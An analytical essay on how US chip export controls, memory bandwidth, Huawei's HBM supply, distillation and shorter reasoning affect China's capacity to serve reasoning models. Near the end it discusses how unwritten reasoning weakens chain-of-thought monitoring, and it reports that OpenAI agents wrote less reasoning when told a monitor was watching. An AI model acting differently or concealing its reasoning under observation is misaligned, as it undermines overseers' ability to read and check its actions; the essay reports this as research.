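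This is probably largely because the rack spreads one model over 72 chips. The rack reads Kimi's weights in 0.87 milliseconds, while the eight H100s take 18. Without speculative decoding, the H100 server can't generate more than about 54 tokens a second for each user, even if it has only one. At 50 tokens a second, each step can last 20 milliseconds, so reading the weights leaves less than two milliseconds for the users' caches. At 20 tokens a second, it leaves more than 30. The H100 server therefore falls furthest behind when users want fast answers, and does much better on work that can wait, such as reasoning overnight on a batch of problems.

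Epoch has since changed how it rates chips for this reason. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an Inference Performance Index that includes memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Li combined the index with chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold while its 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The average chip in use therefore became about 1.8 times better at running agents per unit of arithmetic. If older chips kept their value for inference as well as Somala expected in early 2025, capacity should have grown more slowly than arithmetic.

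A cluster of eight-chip servers from 2023 is still usable for inference, but it has fallen further behind the best new hardware than its arithmetic speed suggests. China's plentiful electricity partly makes up for this, because companies there have enough power to run less efficient chips.

### Memory bandwidth as a control threshold

IFP proposed two ways to bring inference chips under export controls. The United States could add memory bandwidth to the measures that decide whether a chip needs a licence, alongside total processing performance and performance density. Or it could restrict every data-centre chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most leading AI chips. It already controlled exports of HBM sold separately, but not of chips that contained it. IFP thought the second option would make the rules simpler, while a bandwidth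 threshold would be easier to adjust later.

The H200 rule of January 2026 limits both total processing performance and memory bandwidth, and a chip can be much further below one limit than the other. The H20's total processing performance is 2,368, about 11% of what the rule allows, but its bandwidth is 62% of the permitted 6.5 TB/s. The H200 is within both limits, with a bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s, while the B200 exceeds the bandwidth limit at 8 TB/s.

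A limit on each chip's bandwidth is less effective for inference because a buyer can get more bandwidth by buying more chips. At IFP's price of about $12,000, the H20 supplied 0.33 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per dollar, compared with 0.2 for Nvidia's B300 at Epoch's prices. The H20 was therefore a cheap source of bandwidth, even though better chips had more. A limit on the total bandwidth a country can buy would match the aim more closely. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would have as much bandwidth as about 4.2 million H100s.

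Engineers can also reduce how much fast memory a model needs. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, designed its M4 model to keep part of the KV cache on solid-state drives, according to Downing (*MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, 2026). This saves HBM capacity, but drives are far slower than HBM, so the software has to load the right data back into HBM before the model needs it.

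### China's supply of fast memory

China can replace the missing American chips only if its own manufacturers can get enough HBM. Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, split its 2026 model into two versions with the same processor but different memory. The Ascend 950PR, for prefill, uses a cheaper memory that reads 1.6 TB/s, because Huawei has too little HBM for all its chips. The 950DT, for decode, reads 4.0 TB/s, the same as the H20, and does about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second against the H20's 296 trillion. On paper, then, China can already make a better chip than the H20, which Washington argued about for much of 2025.

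Huawei can't make many 950DTs. Epoch AI estimates that they will make up only 320,000 of the 1.5 million AI chips Huawei produces in 2026. Half will be 950PRs, and 430,000 will be 910Cs, the previous model. The 910Cs are made with foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before US controls on it took effect or obtained by smuggling, and the stockpile should run out in 2026. Demand in China already exceeds what Huawei can supply, and the company has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

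Epoch therefore also estimated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much arithmetic, so its total arithmetic capacity is nearly 200 times Huawei's. Its total bandwidth is 71 times Huawei's, because Huawei gets slightly more bandwidth from each gigabyte.

By 2028, the gap in HBM should shrink to 11 to 1, because CXMT, the main Chinese manufacturer, is expanding from 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 to a projected 100,000 in 2028. But by then Nvidia will get about nine times as much arithmetic and 2.9 times as much bandwidth from each gigabyte as Chinese chips do, so the overall gaps will be about 100 to 1 in arithmetic and 32 to 1 in bandwidth.

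Smuggling HBM would increase Huawei's output, but it would remain far below Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply it in 2028, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's. That much HBM would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) concludes that export controls hold back the things Huawei most needs to grow, and that the company is unlikely to catch up by 2030. This is compatible with Somala's 2025 article, which argued that inference favours China. That argument relied on chips China already owned or could still import, while the controls on HBM and chipmaking equipment affect what China can build.

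Chinese companies have published much more encouraging results. MiniMax says that M4 on the 950DT produces 1,589 tokens a second per chip, matching rival models on the GB300. The comparison involves different models as well as different chips, so a more efficient model could explain the whole result. The GB300's output also varies with the software, from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens a second per chip in SemiAnalysis's tests at about 35 tokens a second per user. The chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX has released tests in which its Tiangai 300 beats the H200 on selected tasks, including long contexts (DIGITIMES's *Iluvatar CoreX Tiangai 300 tops Nvidia H200 in select AI inference tests* (2026)). Both results make it plausible that a Chinese chip can serve a good model efficiently, but they don't show how many such chips China can make.

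Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, and its next one is meant to join 8,192, compared with 72 in Nvidia's current racks. Spreading a model over many chips speeds up decode, so this could help with reasoning in particular. But in the larger system, data moving between distant chips has to pass through shared links that may become congested, and Huawei has not published figures showing how well the system works.

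### What China has installed

Satellite images give a partial check on the production estimates. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used the rooftop cooling equipment at Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia to estimate its power, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips it holds. They estimated that it has about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together do as much arithmetic as 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China but has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that it will match 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

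By August 2026, Horinger held only about 11% of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold. Inference can run at many sites, so the total stock of chips is a better guide to how many reasoning queries China can serve. The choice of measure matters more for that total than for Horinger alone.

Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Together they have the arithmetic capacity of about 690,000 H100s and the memory bandwidth of about 850,000. China also had roughly a million H20s by early 2025, with the arithmetic capacity of only 150,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of almost 1.2 million. The two groups together are therefore worth about 2.4 times as many H100s for decode as for training. Adding the H800s would reduce that ratio somewhat, because their balance of arithmetic and bandwidth is about the same as an H100's.

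### How much narrower the gap is

The same comparison is possible for new chips and for whole data centres. The arithmetic figures below and the bandwidth gaps for chips with Chinese HBM come from Epoch and from Cottier and Bye. The other bandwidth gaps were calculated by multiplying the estimated number of chips by the bandwidth of each.

| Comparison | Gap in arithmetic | Gap in memory bandwidth | Arithmetic gap divided by bandwidth gap |
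|---|---|---|---|
| One Nvidia B300 and one Ascend 950DT | 6.75 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 3.4 |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026, all memory sources | 26 to 1 | about 18 to 1 | 1.4 |
| Output in 2026, Chinese HBM only for Huawei | nearly 200 to 1 | 71 to 1 | 2.8 |
| Output in 2028, Chinese HBM only for Huawei | about 100 to 1 | 32 to 1 | 3.1 |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 to 1 | 10 or 11 to 1 | 1.3 |

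The second row has a low ratio because half of Huawei's chips in 2026 are 950PRs, which have little bandwidth. The last row assumes that Colossus 2 uses chips like the B200.

On paper, the chip gap is about 1.3 to 3.4 times narrower for writing long reasoning traces than for training, and the H20s and 910Cs already in China fall in the middle of that range. The gap is hardly narrower for prefill, which depends on arithmetic. Controls aimed at arithmetic left a real opening for reasoning, but mainly through the H20, and the control on HBM now limits what China can build to replace that chip.

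Heim's tenfold American lead is a rough figure for compute in general. If it refers to arithmetic, dividing it by 1.4 to 3 gives a decode lead of about three- to sevenfold. The small fleet in the earlier example would then produce 3 to 6 trillion tokens a day instead of 2 trillion, enough to fully answer 30 to 60% of a billion 10,000-token queries instead of 20%. It would produce fewer than that if its users wanted fast answers, because Nvidia's newest racks outperform older servers by far more than the difference in bandwidth.

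## Distillation and shorter reasoning

A country's chips limit how many operations it can perform, but the number needed for a given answer can fall. A provider can run a smaller model, which does less arithmetic per token, or get the model to write fewer tokens. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, is a common way to make a small model good enough for the job. Length penalties, effort settings and routing shorten the reasoning trace, and the newest models can do some reasoning without writing it out.

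### How a large model trains a small one

DeepSeek released six distilled models alongside R1, and DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how it made them. The researchers collected 800,000 responses that R1 had generated to a large set of questions. They then trained existing open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families to reproduce these responses.

During this training, the small model (the student) reads a question and the first part of R1's response, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program adjusts the student's weights to raise the probability of the token that R1 actually wrote. For a question x and a response made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it minimises

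−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A 10,000-token response therefore gives the student 10,000 small corrections. Some come where R1 drops one approach and tries another, so the student learns to check its work as well as to produce answers.

Reinforcement learning gives a model much less to learn from. In DeepSeek's version, the model answers each question 16 times and each answer gets a score r, mainly for being correct. The program then calculates an advantage for each answer,

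A = (r − mean of the 16 scores) / (standard deviation of the 16 scores)

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from that question. This happens often when a small model works on hard problems. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and they made no meaningful progress on competition mathematics. As their responses grew longer, they began to repeat themselves.

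DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 47.0% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics exam. The version distilled from R1 solved 72.6%. Both versions use the same compute per token, so the gap of almost 26 points came from learning from a better model. The distilled models had no reinforcement learning of their own, and according to *DeepSeek-R1*, adding it could improve them substantially.

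### What a smaller model saves

Arithmetic per token depends mainly on active parameters, of which R1 has 37 billion. The distilled models use all their parameters for every token.

| Model | Active parameters | Arithmetic per token, compared with R1 | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 1 | 79.8% | 86.7% |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70 billion | 1.9 | 70.0% | 86.7% |
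| Qwen 32B, distilled | 32 billion | 0.86 | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 14 billion | 0.38 | 69.7% | 80.0% |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 8 billion | 0.22 | 50.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 7 billion | 0.19 | 55.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 1.5 billion | 0.04 | 28.9% | 52.7% |

The largest distilled model needs almost twice as much arithmetic per token as R1 and scores ten points lower with one attempt. The 32-billion-parameter model uses only 14% less arithmetic per token than R1. The 14-billion-parameter model offers the best trade-off, with 87% of R1's score and 38% of its arithmetic per token. Accuracy falls quickly in smaller models.

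The saving in memory is much larger. Different tokens use different parts of R1, so when a server handles hundreds of users at once, its chips read nearly all 671 billion weights for each decoding step. At one byte per weight, each of eight H20s reads about 84 GB, which takes 21 milliseconds at the chip's rated bandwidth. The 32-billion-parameter model takes up 32 GB, so it fits on a single H20, which can read it in 8 milliseconds, and eight chips could run eight copies. Part of this advantage disappears during long traces, because the Qwen and Llama models don't compress the KV cache as R1 does and so need more memory per token of context.

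A small model can make up for lower accuracy with repeated attempts, but these quickly use up the computation it saves. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model reaches 83.3% with a majority vote among 64 attempts, slightly better than one attempt by R1. If its traces are as long as R1's, those 64 attempts take 12 times as much arithmetic as R1's one. On the same assumption, 64 attempts by the 1.5-billion-parameter model would take 2.6 times as much, and their majority vote scores 27 points lower than R1.

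The small model is more useful as a first try when the provider can check answers. If the 14-billion-parameter model attempts every AIME problem, R1 only has to attempt the 30% that the small model fails. With traces of equal length, this takes an average of 0.38 + 0.30, or 68%, of the compute needed to use R1 for everything. For tasks without a check, somebody has to notice when the small model's answer is wrong.

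Newer open models need as much memory as a medium-sized model but do only as much arithmetic as a very small one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has about a seventh of R1's active parameters. Developers can also train a small model on more text than they would if they wanted only to minimize the cost of training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* observes that recent models are consistently smaller than the size that would minimize that cost, a choice laboratories make when they want cheap inference.

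### Where small models fall behind

Distilled models do best on competition mathematics. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, which scored 9.3%. But GPT-4o did better on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scoring 49.9% to the small model's 33.8%. Guessing would score about 25%, since each question has four options. On recent programming problems, the small model scored 16.9%, about half of GPT-4o's result.

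The same thing happened at the other end of the range. The distilled 70-billion-parameter model solved more than four times as many AIME problems as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which does not write a long trace, but both scored about 65% on GPQA. This is probably because GPQA's science questions depend more on facts. A long trace helps a model work out consequences, but it can't supply a fact that the weights don't contain, and a small model has less room to store facts.

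Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes a 60-step task in 55% of attempts. At 97% per step, it finishes in 16%. On a test of single questions, the two models would score only two points apart. Real agents do correct some of their mistakes, which narrows the gap, but a weaker model may also be worse at correcting them.

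Epoch AI's newsletter *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) mostly stresses how fast inference is getting cheaper, but it predicts that models below some number of parameters will be too small to be strong general-purpose agents, however developers distil them. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, failing more often when a task differs from their training data. They tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the scores in the table above probably overstate how well the small models replace R1 in daily use.

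*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that larger models gain more from each extra token on hard, long tasks, while smaller ones gain more on easier tasks. A provider short of chips can therefore move ordinary questions to a distilled model with little loss, but not the agent sessions that use most of its capacity. By the earlier estimate, the small fleet runs out of capacity once agent sessions reach about 2% of queries.

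### Distilling a rival's model

A company that distils its own large model into a smaller one has already paid to train the large model, so it spends a little more on development and then less on every answer. A company that distils a rival's model saves mainly on development, because it skips much of the work that made that model good. It saves nothing on serving if its student is as large as the model it copies. People arguing about chip denial often treat these two kinds of distillation as the same, but only the first directly reduces the number of chips a country needs to serve its users.

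Buying the training data from a rival would be cheap. If DeepSeek's 800,000 samples averaged 10,000 tokens, they totaled 8 billion tokens. Buying that many would cost $320,000 at the $40 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for the final training run of V3. A company would pay more in practice because it would discard many of the responses and buy others for experiments.

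Anyone could copy R1's traces, but the leading American companies mostly show summaries. A student model trained on final answers and short summaries gets the right answers but little of the reasoning behind them. A company can still use such answers in other ways, such as checking its own model's solutions or grading them during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's comparison of the two training methods is therefore weak evidence of how much a Chinese company could gain from a model whose traces it can't read.

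OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their technical blocks against distillation in 2026. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports that the blocks and the November rule on overseas data centres together delayed flagship models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.AI, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the government and the American laboratories as simultaneously restricting tactics that Chinese companies had long relied on. The headline of Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag behind competitors at up to nine months.

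These reports don't separate the effect of the blocks from that of the chip rule. The rule is unlikely to have caused the delays already visible on 26 November, because it had been in force for only a week and data centres already serving Chinese customers have until mid-February to obtain a licence. The blocks could better explain an early delay, as could data-centre operators who stopped serving those customers before they had to.

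Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, normally leaves six months between major releases and expects this to become 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a forecast of the effect of losing chips alone, and Moonshot has an interest in the outcome. It concerns how fast Moonshot can develop models rather than how many users it can serve.

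The blocks will be hard to enforce against a patient copier, because 8 billion tokens is a small quantity. Meta's employees use about 2 trillion tokens a day, counting input, or 8 billion roughly every six minutes. A company that spread its purchases over many accounts and several months would look much like an ordinary customer. Stricter customer checks would catch more of these purchases but would also burden legitimate customers.

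Blocks also do not affect models that anyone can download. A Chinese company can distil R1, Kimi or gpt-oss-120b on its own chips, and it keeps whatever it learned from American models before the blocks. It can no longer copy abilities that exist only in the newest closed models. That affects the quality of Chinese models in 2027, but it does not raise the cost of running the models Chinese companies already have.

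### Training a model to write less

The reward that produced R1's long traces scored the correctness of the answer and the format of the response but not its length, and responses grew longer throughout training. The researchers capped responses from R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps, which made up most of the run. When they doubled the cap, both accuracy and average length jumped, so at least some of the extra length was useful.

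Developers can add a length penalty to the reward, for example

r = 1 − λ × (tokens / 10,000) for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one

where λ sets how much the developer cares about brevity. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the model answers an easy question correctly four times, with 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. The rewards are 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.92. In DeepSeek's formula for the advantage, these become about +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3, so training strongly favours the shortest answer.

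On a hard question, the model might fail three times and succeed once with 8,000 tokens. The long correct answer then has a reward of 0.92 and an advantage of +1.7, while each failure has an advantage of −0.6, so training favours the long answer despite the length penalty. The formula divides by the spread of the rewards, so even a small penalty has its full effect on questions the model always answers correctly and hardly any on those it usually gets wrong, which is roughly what a developer wants.

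The length penalty can also train a model to skip its final check. A correct answer gets a higher reward without the check than with it, even though the check would have caught an error on a different question. Since benchmarks rarely contain every kind of question users ask, a developer may not notice the loss of accuracy until after release.

Researchers have published many variations, including L1, O1-Pruner, ThinkPrune and DAST, which are all cited in *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (2025). Judging by their titles, some prune long traces, some adapt the length to the difficulty of the problem, and L1 lets the user control how long the model reasons.

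Newer commercial models can match earlier scores on a given test with much shorter reasoning traces. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic substantially cut the length of Claude's reasoning between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Epoch's clearest example is from FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, on which OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached about the same score with 5 million.

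The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6 in eight months, but the cost fell only about threefold, which implies that each GPT-5.2 token cost 2.9 times as much. If price is proportional to computation, GPT-5.2 uses nearly three times as much computation per token, and most of the apparent saving went into a larger or more demanding model. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of either model, and its profit margins on them may differ. Newer chips had probably also made each operation cheaper by December, in which case computation fell by less than cost did.

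The saving was even smaller between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. At maximum effort, Astra used two thirds fewer tokens per coding task than Sol, but each token cost more, so the output cost only about 17% less. Counting tokens alone would therefore overstate the saving. Astra also scores higher on many tests, so a fairer comparison would run it at a lower effort setting where its scores match Sol's, as Epoch did for FrontierMath.

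### Effort settings and routing

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow an effort setting. In L1, the prompt contains a target length, and the reward depends on both whether the answer is correct and how close the response is to that length. The model learns to fit its reasoning to the target. This works better than cutting off a trace at a limit, since a model stopped partway through may not have an answer yet.

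Routing saves compute by sending easy queries to a model that answers at once. Suppose 80% of queries need 500 tokens and the other 20% need 10,000. Perfect routing would average 2,400 tokens per query, less than a quarter of what a service would use if it gave every query 10,000. But the router has to estimate difficulty before the query is answered, so it will make mistakes. If it misclassifies a tenth of each group, the average rises to about 2,970 tokens, and 2% of all queries get a short answer when they needed a long one.

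If a router assigns long reasoning to an easy question, it wastes chip time but the user still gets a good answer. If it assigns too little to a hard question, the user gets a bad answer and may have to ask again. A company with plenty of chips can set its router to use long reasoning whenever a question's difficulty is unclear. A company short of chips has to accept more bad answers, and its users may not know that the same model could have given better ones.

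Measurements of real traffic already include much of the saving from routing. ChatGPT was routing questions automatically when Altman published his figures on the use of reasoning. The estimate of a two- to fourfold increase in average output for chat depends partly on those figures, so subtracting the benefit of routing from it would count that benefit twice. The remaining savings would come from models that still write hundreds of reasoning tokens before answering simple questions, such as what the capital of Australia is.

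### Reasoning without a written trace

A model can answer simple sums and many factual questions using only the computation it does between reading the question and writing the first token of its answer. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and other groups have measured how much models can do this way. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for the reasoning trace.) They used special prompts and fixed answer formats to prevent the models from writing any reasoning first.

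They rated each question's difficulty by the time a person typically needs and by the fewest reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini used in a successful attempt, out of eight attempts. GPT-5.5 answered half of the questions correctly at a difficulty of about three human minutes, or 1,500 o3-mini tokens. The difficulty in human time at which models answer half of the questions correctly has doubled about once a year, although the 95% range for the doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days.

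These results are for 50% reliability, so GPT-5.5 can't necessarily drop every trace of up to 1,500 tokens. A service that must be right nine times in ten could skip the trace only on easier questions. But reasoning models are unfamiliar with being forced to answer at once, so Ward and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound. They also compared their trend with one for software tasks in which models can reason in writing, where the length doubles in about half the time. Most of the gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning.

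In December 2026 AISI, the British institute, published tests of how hard a problem models can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed problems that take such a student about six minutes. At the rate Ward and colleagues measured, this almost sevenfold increase would take nearly three years, although the two studies use different questions and compare the models with different people.

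Whether this saves compute depends on how much larger the model is. Let p be the number of input tokens, a the length of the answer and r the length of the trace that a smaller model would write. If N_small and N_large are the active parameters of the two models, and attention is left out, the larger model needs less arithmetic only if

N_large / N_small < 1 + r / (p + a)

If a small model writes a 1,500-token trace and a 300-token answer to a 200-token question, a larger model that answers without a trace uses less arithmetic as long as it has fewer than 4 times as many active parameters. With 6,000 input tokens, the average prompt length on OpenRouter in late 2025, that limit falls to 1.24 times, because the larger model also has to process the whole prompt.

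The result is better for memory traffic. Leaving out 1,500 of 1,800 written tokens cuts the number of decode steps to a sixth, whatever the length of the prompt. Unwritten reasoning therefore helps most where memory bandwidth is the limit, and it gives users a faster answer. It helps less on a fleet of H20s, which have memory bandwidth to spare but too little arithmetic throughput.

The evidence on what improves unwritten reasoning suggests that a good part of the compute has moved into larger models or longer training. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), found that models reason better without a written trace when the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*,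 a post by draganover (2026), gathers further evidence of a strong correlation. Developers usually lower perplexity with better training methods, or with more parameters or more training text, both of which require more spending on chips.

Epoch AI notes in its newsletter that what a model can work out in a single pass appears to be growing exponentially, and that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to drive this growth. If larger models are the reason, reasoning traces get shorter but each pass through the model takes more compute. FrontierMath results give this some support, since GPT-5.2 used fewer tokens but each token cost more.

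**Looped models.** Wang and colleagues found that some changes in a model's design also improve unwritten reasoning. One possibility is to send each token through the same layers more than once. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, cites an anonymous source who claims that Astra works this way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it, but said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

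Hashim writes that looping gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. The model is smaller because the provider stores the layers only once, which leaves more memory for users' caches. But sending a token through a layer twice takes twice the arithmetic, and the chips usually have to read the layer's weights from memory again. A looped model uses less arithmetic overall only if it writes few enough tokens to offset the extra passes.

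Shorter reasoning makes oversight harder, because companies use other AI systems to read their agents' traces and stop harmful actions, and those systems can't read reasoning that a model never writes down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than they had expected. A developer can keep the traces readable and pay for the additional tokens, but a company short of chips has a stronger reason not to.

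A short trace isn't always a sign of efficiency. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, according to 凤凰网. This would look like an efficiency gain if measured by token count, unless the agents also did worse on the task.

### What the savings depend on

Effort settings and routing are the hardest for the United States to take away, because a company that has a model with different effort settings can change them in software, and anyone can get open models with this feature.

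Distillation and length training need few chips compared with serving. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning ran for 10,400 steps with 512 responses in each, or about 5.3 million responses. Even if they averaged 10,000 tokens, the small fleet in the earlier example, which generates 2 trillion tokens a day, could produce them in less than 40 minutes. Producing the 8 billion tokens for distillation would take about six minutes. Training also involves updating the model's weights, and researchers run many experiments that fail, so the total computing time might be 10 or 100 times higher. That would still be only hours or days for a fleet that size, though it would be a noticeable burden for a small company with a few hundred chips.

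Training the large teacher model is the expensive part of distillation. A student model can learn only what its teacher can do, and *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that going beyond the current limits may still take more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. A country that can't train such a model has to download someone else's or use it through a paid service. The owner may stop offering downloads, and the service may block the country's access.

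Making up for a weaker model takes a lot of inference. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference to get the same result. That increase would more than cancel the 8.6-fold reduction in tokens that Epoch found on FrontierMath. Denying a country chips makes large training runs harder, so it can raise the number of tokens the country needs as well as lower the number it can produce.

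More reinforcement learning is also a poor substitute for inference, if Ord's estimate is even roughly right. In OpenAI's charts for o1, using 100 times as much inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that matching the effect of 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI considers the figure shaky, because it comes from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis, and methods have since improved. In one later study, a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope.

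Of these savings, unwritten reasoning is the most exposed to chip denial. It improves with the quality of the base model, and pre-training a better base model takes the kind of large, tightly connected cluster that the controls have targeted since 2022. A Chinese company could download such a model if someone released one, but Astra's weights are not public. Nor can a company copy this ability by training a small model on Astra's answers, because even an answer that took 40 minutes to work out includes none of the steps.

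## Whether cheaper reasoning eases a shortage

The cost of achieving a given score with an AI model falls several-fold a year. If that continues, a country with too few chips might only have to wait until the chips it has are enough. This is the main objection to the fifth premise, that efficiency gains do not cancel the loss from being denied chips. Defenders of the premise reply that people submit more queries when answers are cheaper, that providers spend the savings on harder tasks, and that the side with more chips can use the same methods.

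### How fast the cost falls

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the fall between April 2024 and late 2025. They took the lowest available token prices for each model from archived pages of Artificial Analysis and multiplied them by the number of tokens the model had used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs. This gives the price of a whole test, which is a fairer measure for reasoning models than the price of a token, because their tokens can be cheap but very numerous. The researchers then removed every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, and fitted an equation equivalent to

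log(price) = a + b × log(score / (1 − score)) − g × t

where t is the time in years, b sets how much more a better score costs, and g is the rate at which the price of an unchanged score falls. The fraction score / (1 − score) is the odds of a right answer. A model that scores 75% has odds of 3 to 1.

On graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. The average for software engineering was similar, but it is based on only 19 models, and the data are also consistent with no fall at all. On the science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models but only 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring group.

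A newer estimate, from Roodman (2026) in *The plunging price of thought*, is that prices have fallen faster, by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, cite a version of o3 from January 2025 that scored 75% on the science questions at a cost of about $0.30 each. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, reports that by mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Luna got roughly the same score for $0.0004 a question. This drop of about 725-fold in under 18 months is far from typical, since a fall of 13-fold a year would have reduced the price only 47-fold in that time.

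Falling prices also overstate what a country short of chips gains. A price can fall because providers accept lower profits or because new chips cost less per operation, and neither lets an existing chip produce more answers. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, where competition should keep profits low, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a gain of about threefold a year. The small fleet in the earlier example could fully answer a fifth of its 10,000-token queries. At that rate of improvement, it could fully answer all of them after about 18 months if users sent no more queries and expected no better answers.

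The best available performance need not get cheaper. Over the same period, the cost of running the science test on the models in the dataset rose, and the cost of the software test stayed roughly flat, although running it on some models cost thousands of dollars. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this to larger models and longer reasoning. Their equation allows the price of a fixed score to fall even when the cost of running the tests does not. Suppose the price of a fixed score falls sevenfold a year, and tripling the odds of a right answer multiplies the price by seven. A user who stays at a score of 50% pays a seventh as much after one year and a forty-ninth after two. But a user who moves up to 75% in the first year and 90% in the second pays the same amount every year, because the odds triple each year, from 1 to 3 to 9.

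### When cheaper answers bring more queries

Economists describe how strongly demand responds to price by its elasticity, ε. If ε is 0.5, a 1% cut in price raises the quantity people buy by about 0.5%. Suppose the compute per query falls by a factor of f and providers pass on the whole saving. The number of queries then grows by a factor of f^ε, and the total compute that users want changes by a factor of

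f^ε / f = f^(ε − 1)

Total demand for compute therefore rises if ε is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The table shows how a threefold improvement affects the small fleet, which initially receives a billion queries a day and can answer 20% of them.

| Elasticity | Queries a day afterwards | Total compute wanted, compared with before | Share the small fleet can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion | 0.33 | 60% |
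| 0.5 | 1.7 billion | 0.58 | 35% |
| 1 | 3 billion | 1 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 5.2 billion | 1.7 | 12% |

(In a real shortage, providers would keep part of the saving, because users would compete for the limited capacity. The table counts the queries people would send if the price just covered the cost.)

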